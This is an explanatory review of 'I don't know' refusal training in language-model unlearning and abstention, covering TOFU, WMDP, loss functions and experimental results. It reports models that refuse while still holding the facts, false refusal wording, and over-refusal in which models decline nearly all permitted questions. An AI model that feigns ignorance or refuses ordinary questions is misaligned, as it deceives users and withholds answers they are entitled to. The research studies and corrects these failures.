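# Training language models to answer "I don't know": refusal placeholders in unlearning and abstention training

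## Background: forget sets, retain sets and two uses of "I don't know"

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples can teach the model facts, a style of reply, or to decline to answer. If a developer fine-tunes the model on a question paired with the reply "I don't know", the model becomes more likely to give that reply to that question and similar ones. A stock reply like this, used in place of the true answer, is called a refusal template or placeholder.

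Researchers use the technique for two purposes. In machine unlearning, they try to make a trained model stop giving out particular content, such as a person's private details, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for building weapons, without having to train a new model. In abstention training, they try to make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong. Both can use the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

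### The fine-tuning loss

A training example $x$ consists of a question $q$ and an answer $a$. The model, with weights $w$, takes in the question and the answer up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is near zero when the model gives that token almost all the probability and large when it gives it very little. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, average this quantity over the tokens of the answer:

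$$\ell(x,w)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\mathrm{NLL}_w\big(a_i \mid [q,a_{<i}]\big)$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<i}$ is the answer tokens before the $i$-th. The tokens of the question do not count towards the loss. The loss on a dataset $S$, written $L(S,w)$, is the mean of $\ell$ over its examples, and training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower it. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true, so replacing $a$ with "I don't know" makes the same procedure raise the probability of "I don't know".

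### What unlearning aims at

Unlearning divides the data into a forget set, which holds the question-answer pairs or texts whose content the model should stop giving out, and a retain set, which holds data on which the model should keep performing as before. The usual standard of success is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, formally defines unlearning as the search for an output distribution $p_u$ that minimizes the distance $D(p_u,p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the output distribution of that retrained model. The resulting model would reveal as little as possible about the forget set and perform as well as before on everything else.

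Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call this standard retrain equivalence and argue that methods using only gradients from the forget set cannot guarantee it. Developers train models in stages, and two models trained on the same datasets in a different order end up with different weights. For linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine, they prove that the predictions of two such models diverge exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so at most one can stay close to the retrained model. Their experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed the same divergence within a few updates. The argument does not cover methods that also train on the retain set, as refusal training usually does.

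Refusal templates may not produce retrain equivalence, because a model that never saw a person's details may well make up answers about them instead of replying "I don't know". Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, observed something similar in image generators. When asked for a Van Gogh-style picture, models trained without any such pictures consistently produced the same wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. A language model that refuses every question in the forget set may therefore do what its developer wants and still behave quite differently from the retrained model.

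### The TOFU benchmark

Checking the standard requires a retrained model, and retraining a large commercial model just for a comparison is far too expensive. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids the problem by making the content small and new. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in total, from attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. Because these authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does teach the content, raising the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

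Three tasks then require the model to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), with the other authors as the retain set. The comparison model (the "retain model") is the same base model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which takes little enough compute to be practical. Two further sets of questions, about real authors and about world facts, measure how far any damage spreads.

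One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the correct answer is historical fiction. TOFU uses three measures to score how a model handles such a question.

The first score is the probability of the correct answer given the question, raised to the power $1/|a|$ so that long answers do not automatically score lower. This score, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, equals $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the fine-tuning loss.

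ROUGE instead scores the text the model writes. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that reappear in the same order in the model's answer. This is a rough measure of accuracy. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books. A short answer that correctly names J.K. Rowling can score lower than a full sentence that copies the reference's wording but gets the name wrong.

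The truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording, and five false versions, $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$, built on the same template, for example one in which Montenegro's main genre is romance. The ratio is

$$R=\frac{\big(s(\hat a_1)+s(\hat a_2)+\dots+s(\hat a_5)\big)/5}{s(\tilde a)}$$

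where $s$ is the length-adjusted probability that serves as the first score. Suppose a model gives the paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the false versions 0.1 on average. The ratio is then 0.125, and the model plainly still favours the truth. A ratio near 1 means that it favours neither. For refusal training this is the most telling of the three scores, because it does not depend on what the model says aloud. A model can reply "I don't know" about Montenegro, score close to zero on ROUGE, and still have a low truth ratio.

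TOFU condenses these scores into two numbers. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine values: probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, the real authors and the world facts. A single value near zero lowers the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. For example, eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31.

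Forget quality tests whether the unlearned model resembles the retain model. It compares the two models' truth ratios on every question in the forget set using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The score is the test's p-value. A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure. Retain models trained on different shares of the data scored between 0.77 and 0.99 against one another, while a model that had undergone no unlearning scored about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% task. The same model scored $5\times10^{-4}$ on the 1% task, which has only 40 questions, so values from different tasks are not comparable.

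Forget quality can also mislead in other ways. When Maini and colleagues tested the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on data about any of the authors, it scored only 0.003 against the retain model of the 10% task. It failed despite having nothing to forget, presumably because it had not learned the style of the questions and answers about the other 180 authors. They also warn that a model reduced to gibberish may pass because it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so they report forget quality alongside model utility.

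Cho and colleagues found a worse case. They applied an unlearning method to a Llama 3.1 model on the 1% task, and the base-10 logarithm of its forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. That score is still a clear failure, though a reader comparing methods would take it for progress. But the model continued to reproduce original answers word for word, including the detail that one invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they recomputed the score with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05.

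None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried, including refusal training, reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 1% task. Later methods do better. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), for example, reports higher forget quality on the 10% task than any of those four. TOFU remains a standard test. The evaluation framework *OpenUnlearning* lists it as one of three leading benchmarks, and newer work such as *TULIP* (2026) still computes forget quality the same way.

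### Gradient ascent, RMU and WMDP

Papers throughout the literature compare refusal training with two other methods. The first, gradient ascent (GA), reverses fine-tuning by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less probable. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) showed that GA could make language models forget chosen passages, with little harm to the larger models. GA did more damage on TOFU, where model utility fell sharply when the forget set was 5% or 10% of the data. Because the loss has no upper limit, GA has no natural stopping point.

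Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, choose one layer and a fixed random direction. Training pushes the layer's activations on forget-set text towards a large vector in that direction, which later layers cannot use. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text close to their original values.

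Li and colleagues built RMU alongside a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has more than 3,600 four-choice questions, written by experts, on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but safe to publish. The forget set consists of biology papers and GitHub passages on related subjects, not the questions themselves. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this arrangement. RMU lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it fell sharply in related subjects such as virology.

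WMDP's target is chance accuracy, and it uses no retrained model. Miao and colleagues object that even perfect unlearning may not reduce accuracy to chance, because a model can sometimes work out the right option about something it has forgotten. The test also leaves no room for "I don't know", since it takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. A model that has only learned to decline in conversation may therefore score as well as it did before.

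### The same sentence, true and false

Gradient ascent makes the right answer less likely but does not specify what the model should say instead. Ren and colleagues say this motivated several alternatives, including fine-tuning the model to answer forget-set questions with a fixed reply such as "I don't know". They class that method as suppression rather than removal, because it tries only to keep the content out of the output, and the weights may still encode it. Suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but it may not satisfy a legal duty to delete someone's data.

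In unlearning, the developer chooses questions for their content, whereas in abstention training the choice depends on how the model performs on them. The model can usually answer the unlearning questions, which is why the developer wants to train it not to. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly, as any refusal to answer, and allows three grounds for it: nobody could answer the question, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values. Abstention training in the narrower sense concerns only the model's own lack of knowledge or confidence. In one procedure the paper describes, researchers take a model's answers to a set of questions, replace the wrong or uncertain ones with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result.

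Two models might both reply "I don't know" to the question about Carmen Montenegro. The first has never seen her name and has learned to decline when it would otherwise guess, so its reply is true. The second learned her biography from TOFU and then went through refusal training. Its reply is false if it still gives "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance", but true if the training erased the fact. The honesty of an unlearned model's refusal therefore depends on what is left in the weights.

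TOFU supplies about a hundred refusal templates, and some are false whether or not the model has forgotten the answer. One reads "My training didn't cover that information", which is untrue for a model fine-tuned on all 200 authors. Another, "Sorry, I am unable to answer that", is a much weaker claim.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, treat honesty as a separate requirement of unlearning. An honest model recognises what it does and does not know, and expresses this consistently when a question is rephrased or repeated. They found that a refusal-trained model could decline a large share of forget-set questions and still do well on WMDP's multiple-choice version. They call the knowledge it withholds masked knowledge, as opposed to honest ignorance. Their requirement also differs from retrain equivalence, because a model that invents a genre for Montenegro might match the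 retrained model perfectly, but Gu and colleagues would still count the invention as dishonest.

The choice of questions probably also affects what the model learns from the loss. Abstention training pairs refusals with questions the model gets wrong or is unsure about, so any internal sign of uncertainty can help it predict when to refuse. In unlearning, the model is confident about the questions it is trained to refuse, so that sign is missing or misleading and the model has to rely on something else, such as the author's name or the phrasing. This is consistent with preliminary experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which refusal training on a forget set tended to tie "I don't know" to particular trigger patterns, and the refusals often failed to carry over to reworded questions.

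## How the objective relabels questions and what it changes

Refusal training for unlearning changes the training data but not the loss function. The developer replaces the answer to each question in the forget set with a refusal drawn at random from a fixed pool. For example, the sentence about historical fiction that answers the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre might be replaced with "That's a mystery to me as well." To protect the model's other answers, the developer mixes in ordinary question-answer pairs from the retain set.

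### The loss

Maini and colleagues write $S_R$ for the retain set and $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ for the forget-set questions with refusals attached, and minimise

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(S_R,w)+L(S_F^{\text{idk}},w)$$

where $L$ is the same average loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. Both terms have a plus sign, since training should make the retained answers and the refusals more probable. The true answers to the forget-set questions appear in neither term. The loss also has a floor. It cannot go below zero, so its pull weakens as the model learns to refuse, whereas gradient ascent can keep pushing indefinitely.

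Because each term is an average, 40 refusals together count as much as thousands of retained answers. Maini and colleagues also wanted the computation needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the forget set, so they draw at most one retained pair for every forget-set pair. On the 1% task, five epochs (passes through the 40 questions) use 200 refusals and at most 200 of the 3,960 retained pairs. With 32 pairs per batch, the model's weights are updated only a few times.

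Maini and colleagues call this method "preference optimization", after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. They tried DPO itself and found it unstable. The name is misleading for the loss above, which compares no replies and is plain supervised fine-tuning, but it has stuck: *CURaTE* (2026) still labels the method "PO". Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the clearer name "IDK fine-tune" and write the forget-set term as

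$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F,\;y\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

with $x$ a forget-set question, $y$ a refusal from the pool $D_{\text{IDK}}$ and $\theta$ the weights. This is the same objective except that it does not divide by the length of the refusal, so longer refusals count for more.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) print the formula with an extra minus sign in front of the expectation. Minimising that version would make refusals less probable. Their models did learn to withhold the forgotten names, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula. They call the relabelled pairs "benign placeholder samples" and class the IDK objective as safety training, not unlearning, because in their view it only teaches the model to refuse.

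### The pool of refusals

Most of TOFU's roughly 100 refusal templates begin with "I" or "I'm", and most of the others begin with "That" or "My". The answers they replace usually begin differently, often with the author's name. The model's first token can therefore determine whether it answers or refuses, which considerably affects what happens to the true answer.

The later paper *CURaTE* enlarges the pool to 229 refusals written by GPT-4o, which it uses both for its own method and for the refusal-trained models it compares against. This variety keeps the model from learning one fixed string, but it makes refusals harder to count. Gu and colleagues use a program that searches each reply for phrases such as "unable to answer", single words such as "unclear", and an opening "No". A factual answer that starts with "No" would presumably count as a refusal too. They checked the program against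 GPT-4.1 mini's judgments of 4,000 replies. They also measured refusal rates with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure, since the instruction itself can cause refusals.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps may need relabelling too. *R-TOFU* (2025) adapts the TOFU benchmark to such models and compares several ways of relabelling. "Direct IDK" puts a flat refusal into the reasoning itself, while "Reasoned IDK" trains the model on a coherent chain of thought that ends in uncertainty. On the 1% task, Reasoned IDK had an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.56 for a third variant, "Answer IDK", and 0.48 for Direct IDK. *R-TOFU* attributes the advantage of Reasoned IDK to the plausible path to uncertainty, which blocks other lines of reasoning that could reconstruct the answer. But if the model still retains the fact, Reasoned IDK trains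 it to write a whole false account of why it does not know, rather than a single false sentence.

### Knowledge sanitization, the forerunner

A few months before TOFU, Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, trained models to say "I don't know" about chosen facts. They picked five answers at random from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for the model to forget. If one of these was Rudyard Kipling, they trained the model to reply "I don't know" when asked who wrote the poem "If". They relabelled sixteen questions for each answer and mixed the resulting 80 pairs with retained pairs in a ratio of 15 to 85, which had worked best in preliminary tests. Every relabelled question got the reply "I don't know", because that phrase did better than alternatives such as "I cannot provide an answer". They trained only small add-on matrices in the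 model's MLP layers, because earlier research had located factual knowledge there.

LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the targeted questions fell from 74.0% to 7.0%, while its accuracy on other trivia questions stayed nearly the same, at 49.8% compared with 49.9% before. Without the retained pairs, accuracy on the other questions dropped to 11.8%. Gradient ascent without retained pairs reduced both accuracies to zero.

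The model replied with the trained phrase to 74.3% of the targeted questions and 10.2% of the untargeted ones. On the untargeted questions, it lost almost no correct answers, while replies that were neither correct nor refusals fell from 50.1% to 40.0%. On balance, the refusals there replaced answers that would have been wrong. Abstention training aims for this result, but here it was a side effect.

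### Why name a reply at all

Ishibashi and Shimodaira also made the main argument for specifying what the model should output, which is that training it only to suppress an answer may leave it giving a false one. Suppose a user asks for John Smith's address, which the model has learned is 1234 Oak Street. After such training, the model may answer "9876 Main Street". This keeps the real address private but gives the user a false one that they have no reason to doubt.

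*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the way a model turns its scores for possible tokens into probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others, and a loss that only penalises the true answer does not determine which. The freed probability may go to a plausible falsehood or to nonsense. Maini and colleagues saw nonsense from a model trained with a variant of gradient ascent. Its answer to a question about what was next for the invented author Raven Marais trailed off into "running running running".

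The retrained model is a poor example of how to reply to forget-set questions, and an unlearning method that copied it perfectly would make up answers to most of them. Yuan and colleagues tested TOFU's version of this model, trained without the forget set, on those questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one and labelled it a hallucination if it responded directly to the question and contradicted the facts. Admissions of ignorance did not count. By this test, 74% of the answers were hallucinations. For example, the parents of the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa are a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, but the model said they were a renowned makeup artist and a dedicated research scientist.

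Yuan and colleagues argue that this creates a legal risk. Someone who has asked for their data to be removed cannot tell whether a false statement comes from the unlearning or is an ordinary model error. Other people may believe the statement and repeat it, and the person may then have to reveal the true facts to correct it.

The 74% figure probably overstates the problem outside TOFU. The reference model had just been fine-tuned on 3,600 questions about authors, all with confident, detailed answers, which very likely taught it to answer any question about an author. A commercial assistant that has learned to admit ignorance should invent less. Still, the argument requires only that never-trained models often make things up, and the experiment supports that.

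The main reply to the argument is that a stock refusal also differs from how a model that never saw the data would answer, and it may even draw attention to what the developer removed. If a model answers questions about 180 authors but claims to know nothing about another, a curious user has reason to ask why.

The disagreement is about whether unlearning should reproduce the retrained model or serve the person reading the reply. Yuan and colleagues lean towards the second aim, and recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the content or show ignorance of it. Their method for avoiding the content without a refusal trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability. This produces no false biographies, but the model answered forget-set questions with a string of meaningless characters. For a system that answers the public, a plain refusal is surely better.

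### Why the true answer's probability hardly falls

A model that always replies "I don't know" gives the true answer almost no probability as a complete reply. But the tokens that carry the fact can keep nearly all of their probability given the words that precede them in the answer, because the training loss for these questions is computed on the tokens of the refusal.

At each position in a refusal, the loss compares the model's probabilities with the correct next token $t$. If $z_v$ is the model's score for a token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, then

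$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction. It raises the score of the correct token and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. Take the question about Montenegro and suppose that the model would begin its answer with "Carmen" with probability 0.97. When the training reply begins with "I", the score for "I" goes up and "Carmen" takes almost the whole downward push.

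At the second position, the model is given the question followed by "I" and learns to continue with "don't" or something similar. The relabelled data never contains the question followed by "Carmen", so nothing directly lowers the probability of "historical fiction" after "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of". That probability may still shift, since the same weights produce all the model's predictions. But the retained pairs work against this by continuing to reward the model for completing similar sentences about other authors.

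An invented example shows how little this does to TOFU's probability score. Let the true answer have 20 tokens, each with probability 0.97. After refusal training the first has fallen to 0.015 and the other 19 are unchanged. The score is the whole answer's probability raised to the power 1/20, so it changes by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.015}{0.97}\right)^{1/20}\approx 0.81$$

which is a fall of just 19%, from 0.97 to about 0.79. The probability that the model writes the whole sentence, without the adjustment for length, falls from 54% to under 1%.

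Both numbers are right, but they measure different things. The model will almost never begin the true answer on its own, but if it were given the first word, the rest of the sentence would be as probable as before. Because the score is adjusted for length, it also falls less when the answer is longer. With a two-token answer, the same drop in the first token's probability would cut the score by 88%. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so a single token has little effect.

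Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on TOFU by training a Llama-2 chat model with the IDK objective and with gradient ascent, each combined with the ordinary loss on retained data. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using facts about 20 real people that the model had learned during its original training. The table gives ROUGE (the overlap between the model's reply and the true answer) and the probability of the true answer, both on the forget set after training.

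| Forget set | Gradient ascent: ROUGE | Gradient ascent: probability | IDK: ROUGE | IDK: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| TOFU, 5% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| TOFU, 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Real people | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The last row is the most informative because it can be compared with the values before training, when ROUGE was 0.81 and the probability was 0.39. The IDK objective removed practically all trace of the answers from the model's replies but lowered the probability of those answers by only about 4%. On the 1% task, by contrast, gradient ascent made the true answers improbable, but the model still produced text that overlapped with them.

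Yuan and colleagues describe the effect of refusal training on the probability as small. That description fits the results for real people better than those for TOFU, where the model had learned to reproduce the answers, so their probability must have started much higher than 0.60. How to read the TOFU figures depends on which formula was used. Yuan and colleagues say they follow TOFU, but the formula they print is a plain average of the token probabilities. In a 20-token answer, a collapse in one token's probability can lower that average by at most 0.05, so under the printed formula some later tokens must also have lost probability. Under TOFU's own formula, the invented answer would score 0.72 if only its first token's probability fell, to about 0.0025. The published numbers do not show which happened.

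Miao and colleagues tested only the tokens that carry the fact. They had GPT-4o mini turn each answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and recorded the model's probabilities for the words that filled the blank. They then used a statistical test to compare these with estimated probabilities for a model trained without the forget set. For Llama-2-7B with a tenth of the data to forget, the p-value was 1.0 for a retrained model, $1.0\times10^{-33}$ for the model before unlearning and $1.7\times10^{-32}$ for the refusal-trained model. The p-values for the other five methods, including gradient ascent, were also below $10^{-29}$. The p-value does not show in which direction the probabilities differ, so gradient ascent may have failed by pushing them too low. Yuan and colleagues found high probabilities for the IDK objective, which makes it more likely that the refusal-trained model still held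 the facts.

### Results on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tested the objective on Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, training for five epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. On the 1% task, which none of their four methods passed, forget quality never rose above 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi. Phi still fell short after ten epochs. Llama's model utility stayed fairly stable on this task, but the training did not bring the model close to one that had never seen the two authors.

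The probability of the first token may explain this. Forget quality compares truth ratios, and in TOFU's example about Montenegro the correct paraphrase and the false version both begin "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is". If refusal training makes "Carmen" an unlikely first word, both scores shrink by about the same factor and the ratio barely changes. For example, if the score fell from 0.8 to 0.65 for the paraphrase and from 0.1 to 0.08 for the false answers, the ratio would still be about 0.125. Real models follow this pattern only roughly. For the real people in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a rescaled truth ratio, which is zero when the model favours neither answer, fell from 0.61 to 0.48, so the model still clearly preferred the truth, though less than before.

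Refusal training scores much better on a measure that also takes account of the text of the replies. One such measure is forget efficacy, which Yuan and colleagues define as 1 minus the average of five scores on the forget set. Three of these depend on what the model writes: ROUGE, similarity in meaning to the model's earlier reply, and whether the true answer follows from the new reply. The other two are the probability and the rescaled truth ratio. On the 1% task, the IDK objective scored 0.77 and gradient ascent 0.59. About 97% of the IDK objective's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 came from the probability and the truth ratio. The same kind of training can therefore look like a failure by forget quality and a fair success by forget efficacy.

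On the larger forget sets, the 5% and 10% tasks, Maini and colleagues found that all four methods severely lowered model utility. With the IDK objective on Llama, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then gradually recovered while forget quality declined. They call this path a "zig-zag" and saw it in one other method, gradient ascent with a loss on retained data. They attribute it to instability in how both methods balance a forget-set loss against a retain-set loss.

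In refusal training, the first updates probably teach the model to refuse questions about authors in general, because the forget-set and retain-set questions look so alike. Training on the retain-set pairs would then teach it to answer again, including some questions about the authors it should have forgotten. If so, the result depends heavily on when training stops. Stopping early leaves a model that refuses too much, while further training may recover utility but undo some of the forgetting.

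## Refusals that spread to questions the model should answer

In TOFU's 5% task, a model should refuse 200 questions about ten invented authors and answer everything else normally. Yuan and colleagues trained a model for this task using the IDK objective with the usual loss on retained data, and the model refused almost everything. Refusing questions that a model could and should answer is called over-refusal. The model's ROUGE score was 0.013 on the retained authors, no higher than on the forget set, and zero on world facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Training on the smaller 1% task did less damage, with scores of 0.47 on the retained authors and 0.87 on the world facts.

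### Why an ordinary retain loss does not stop the spread

Forget and retain questions often differ only in the author's name. An update that makes "I don't know" more probable after one will therefore have a similar effect on the other, unless other training teaches the model to distinguish them by the name. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) found more generally that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain data are closer in meaning.

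The retain loss supplies some of that training. It raises the probability of the right first word of a retained answer, which also lowers the probability of "I". But TOFU averages the loss over the answer's tokens, so the first token has only a small weight. Suppose a retained answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.97, and the first then drops to 0.015 because the model has started to refuse. The average loss rises only from 0.03 to 0.24, although the model now almost never gives the answer. The first token of a ten-token refusal in the forget set has twice as much weight, because the loss is averaged over half as many tokens.

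Consistent with this account, the 5% model that refused almost everything still assigned a probability of 0.74 to the correct answers about retained authors. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary retain losses control the wrong quantity. These losses maintain the probability of the correct answer, which refusal training barely lowers, but have no term to keep refusal training from raising the probability of a refusal.

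Another common retain loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities on retained answers close to their values before unlearning. This loss was no better at preventing the collapse. When *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) paired it with the IDK objective, model utility was 0.00 on the 5% task and 0.04 on the 10% task.

Gentler training can avoid the collapse, but then the model forgets less. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, ran the same 5% task with learning rates adjusted to keep utility similar across methods. (They call the method "DPO", but the formula they print is the IDK loss.) With an ordinary retain loss, ROUGE was 0.90 on the retained authors and 0.37 on the forget set. Refusals share almost no words with the true answers, so a score of 0.37 means the model still answered at least a third of the questions it should have refused. With the loss that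 tracks the original probabilities, both scores were 0.88, so the model had hardly unlearned anything.

### The answer preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to penalise refusals to retained questions directly. For a retained question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they draw a refusal $y'$ from the same pool that supplies the forget set and minimise the answer preservation (AP) loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y'\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta)}\right)\right]$$

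Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss is small when the answer is much more probable than the refusal. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log p(y'\mid x;\theta)-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big)\big],\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\left(p_{\text{answer}}/p_{\text{refusal}}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Each training step therefore lowers the probability of the refusal and raises that of the answer, with the same weight $W$ on both. The first half is gradient ascent on the refusal. Unlike plain gradient ascent, it fades as it succeeds, because $W$ shrinks when the refusal becomes improbable. The value of $\beta$ determines how early the correction starts:

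| Answer's probability divided by refusal's | $W$ at $\beta=1$ | $W$ at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.72 |

At $\beta=1$, the loss does very little until the refusal is nearly as probable as the answer. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, more than a quarter of the full weight applies even when the answer is 10,000 times as probable as the refusal. The ratios at the start of training are probably far larger, since they compare whole replies. A ten-token refusal whose tokens each have probability 0.05 has a total probability of about $10^{-13}$. If the answer has probability 0.5, $W$ would be about 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ and practically zero at $\beta=1$.

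The full method, IDK+AP, adds this loss to the IDK loss on the forget set and drops the ordinary retain loss. On TOFU it prevented the collapse and cost little forgetting, as Yuan and colleagues' figures for model utility and forget efficacy show:

| TOFU task | IDK with ordinary retain loss: utility | Forget efficacy | IDK+AP: utility | Forget efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
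| 5% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

They repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On the 5% task, the model kept a utility of 0.75 with either the ordinary retain loss or AP. But with the ordinary loss it hardly forgot anything, and its forget efficacy was 0.26, compared with 0.74 for IDK+AP. The ordinary loss had made the model refuse everything under full fine-tuning, so only AP worked in both settings.

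*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) deals with the same problem in models that process images as well as text. During training, the model writes its own replies to retained questions. At every token, the loss pulls its probabilities towards those of a frozen copy whose prompt includes the right answer. If the model starts to refuse, this loss applies to the refusal itself, whereas an ordinary retain loss covers only the tokens of the correct answer.

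### Real people and general knowledge

Yuan and colleagues also measured how far refusals spread in an experiment on real people, such as the Italian film director Dario Argento, about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already answer questions. The forget set had 20 questions about each of 20 people. The retain set covered another 20 people, and the researchers measured utility on a third group of 20 who were not in the unlearning data. They also ran general benchmarks, including TriviaQA.

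| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Utility on neighbouring people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6145 | 0.3040 | 0.5108 |
| IDK with ordinary retain loss | 0.0000 | 0.8210 | 0.2477 |
| IDK+AP | 0.5311 | 0.8244 | 0.3360 |
| IDK with ordinary retain loss, LoRA | 0.0000 | 0.7979 | 0.4628 |
| IDK+AP, LoRA | 0.5349 | 0.8237 | 0.4706 |

With the ordinary retain loss, no reply about the neighbouring people implied the correct answer. This made one of the six components of utility zero, and because utility is their harmonic mean, it was zero too. Yet the probability of the correct answers had risen slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. The model could still have produced them, but the training had taught it to refuse instead. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Yuan and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths for this method and reported the best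 result.

AP restored most of the lost utility with almost the same forget efficacy, but the score of 0.5311 overstates the recovery. The share of replies about neighbouring people that implied the correct answer fell from 63% before unlearning to 44% after IDK+AP.

AP mainly protects the kind of question in its retain set, and it helped general knowledge less. TriviaQA accuracy fell by about half with the ordinary retain loss and by about a third with AP. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because TriviaQA's short questions and answers resemble the forget set in form. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.32 without AP and to 0.27 with it. The average over five benchmarks was about 0.50 for both methods.

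LoRA, by contrast, preserved most of the TriviaQA score with either loss, but without AP the model still refused every question about the neighbouring people. Small weight changes therefore seem to reduce the damage on distant subjects, while nearby subjects need a loss that acts directly on the refusals.

### Repeated unlearning

A company that receives deletion requests would have to unlearn repeatedly. To simulate this, Yuan and colleagues removed a tenth of TOFU's fictitious authors in each of nine rounds, using the remaining data as the retain set. IDK+AP preserved model utility at first, but utility declined in the last few rounds and was close to zero once the model had forgotten 90% of the data.

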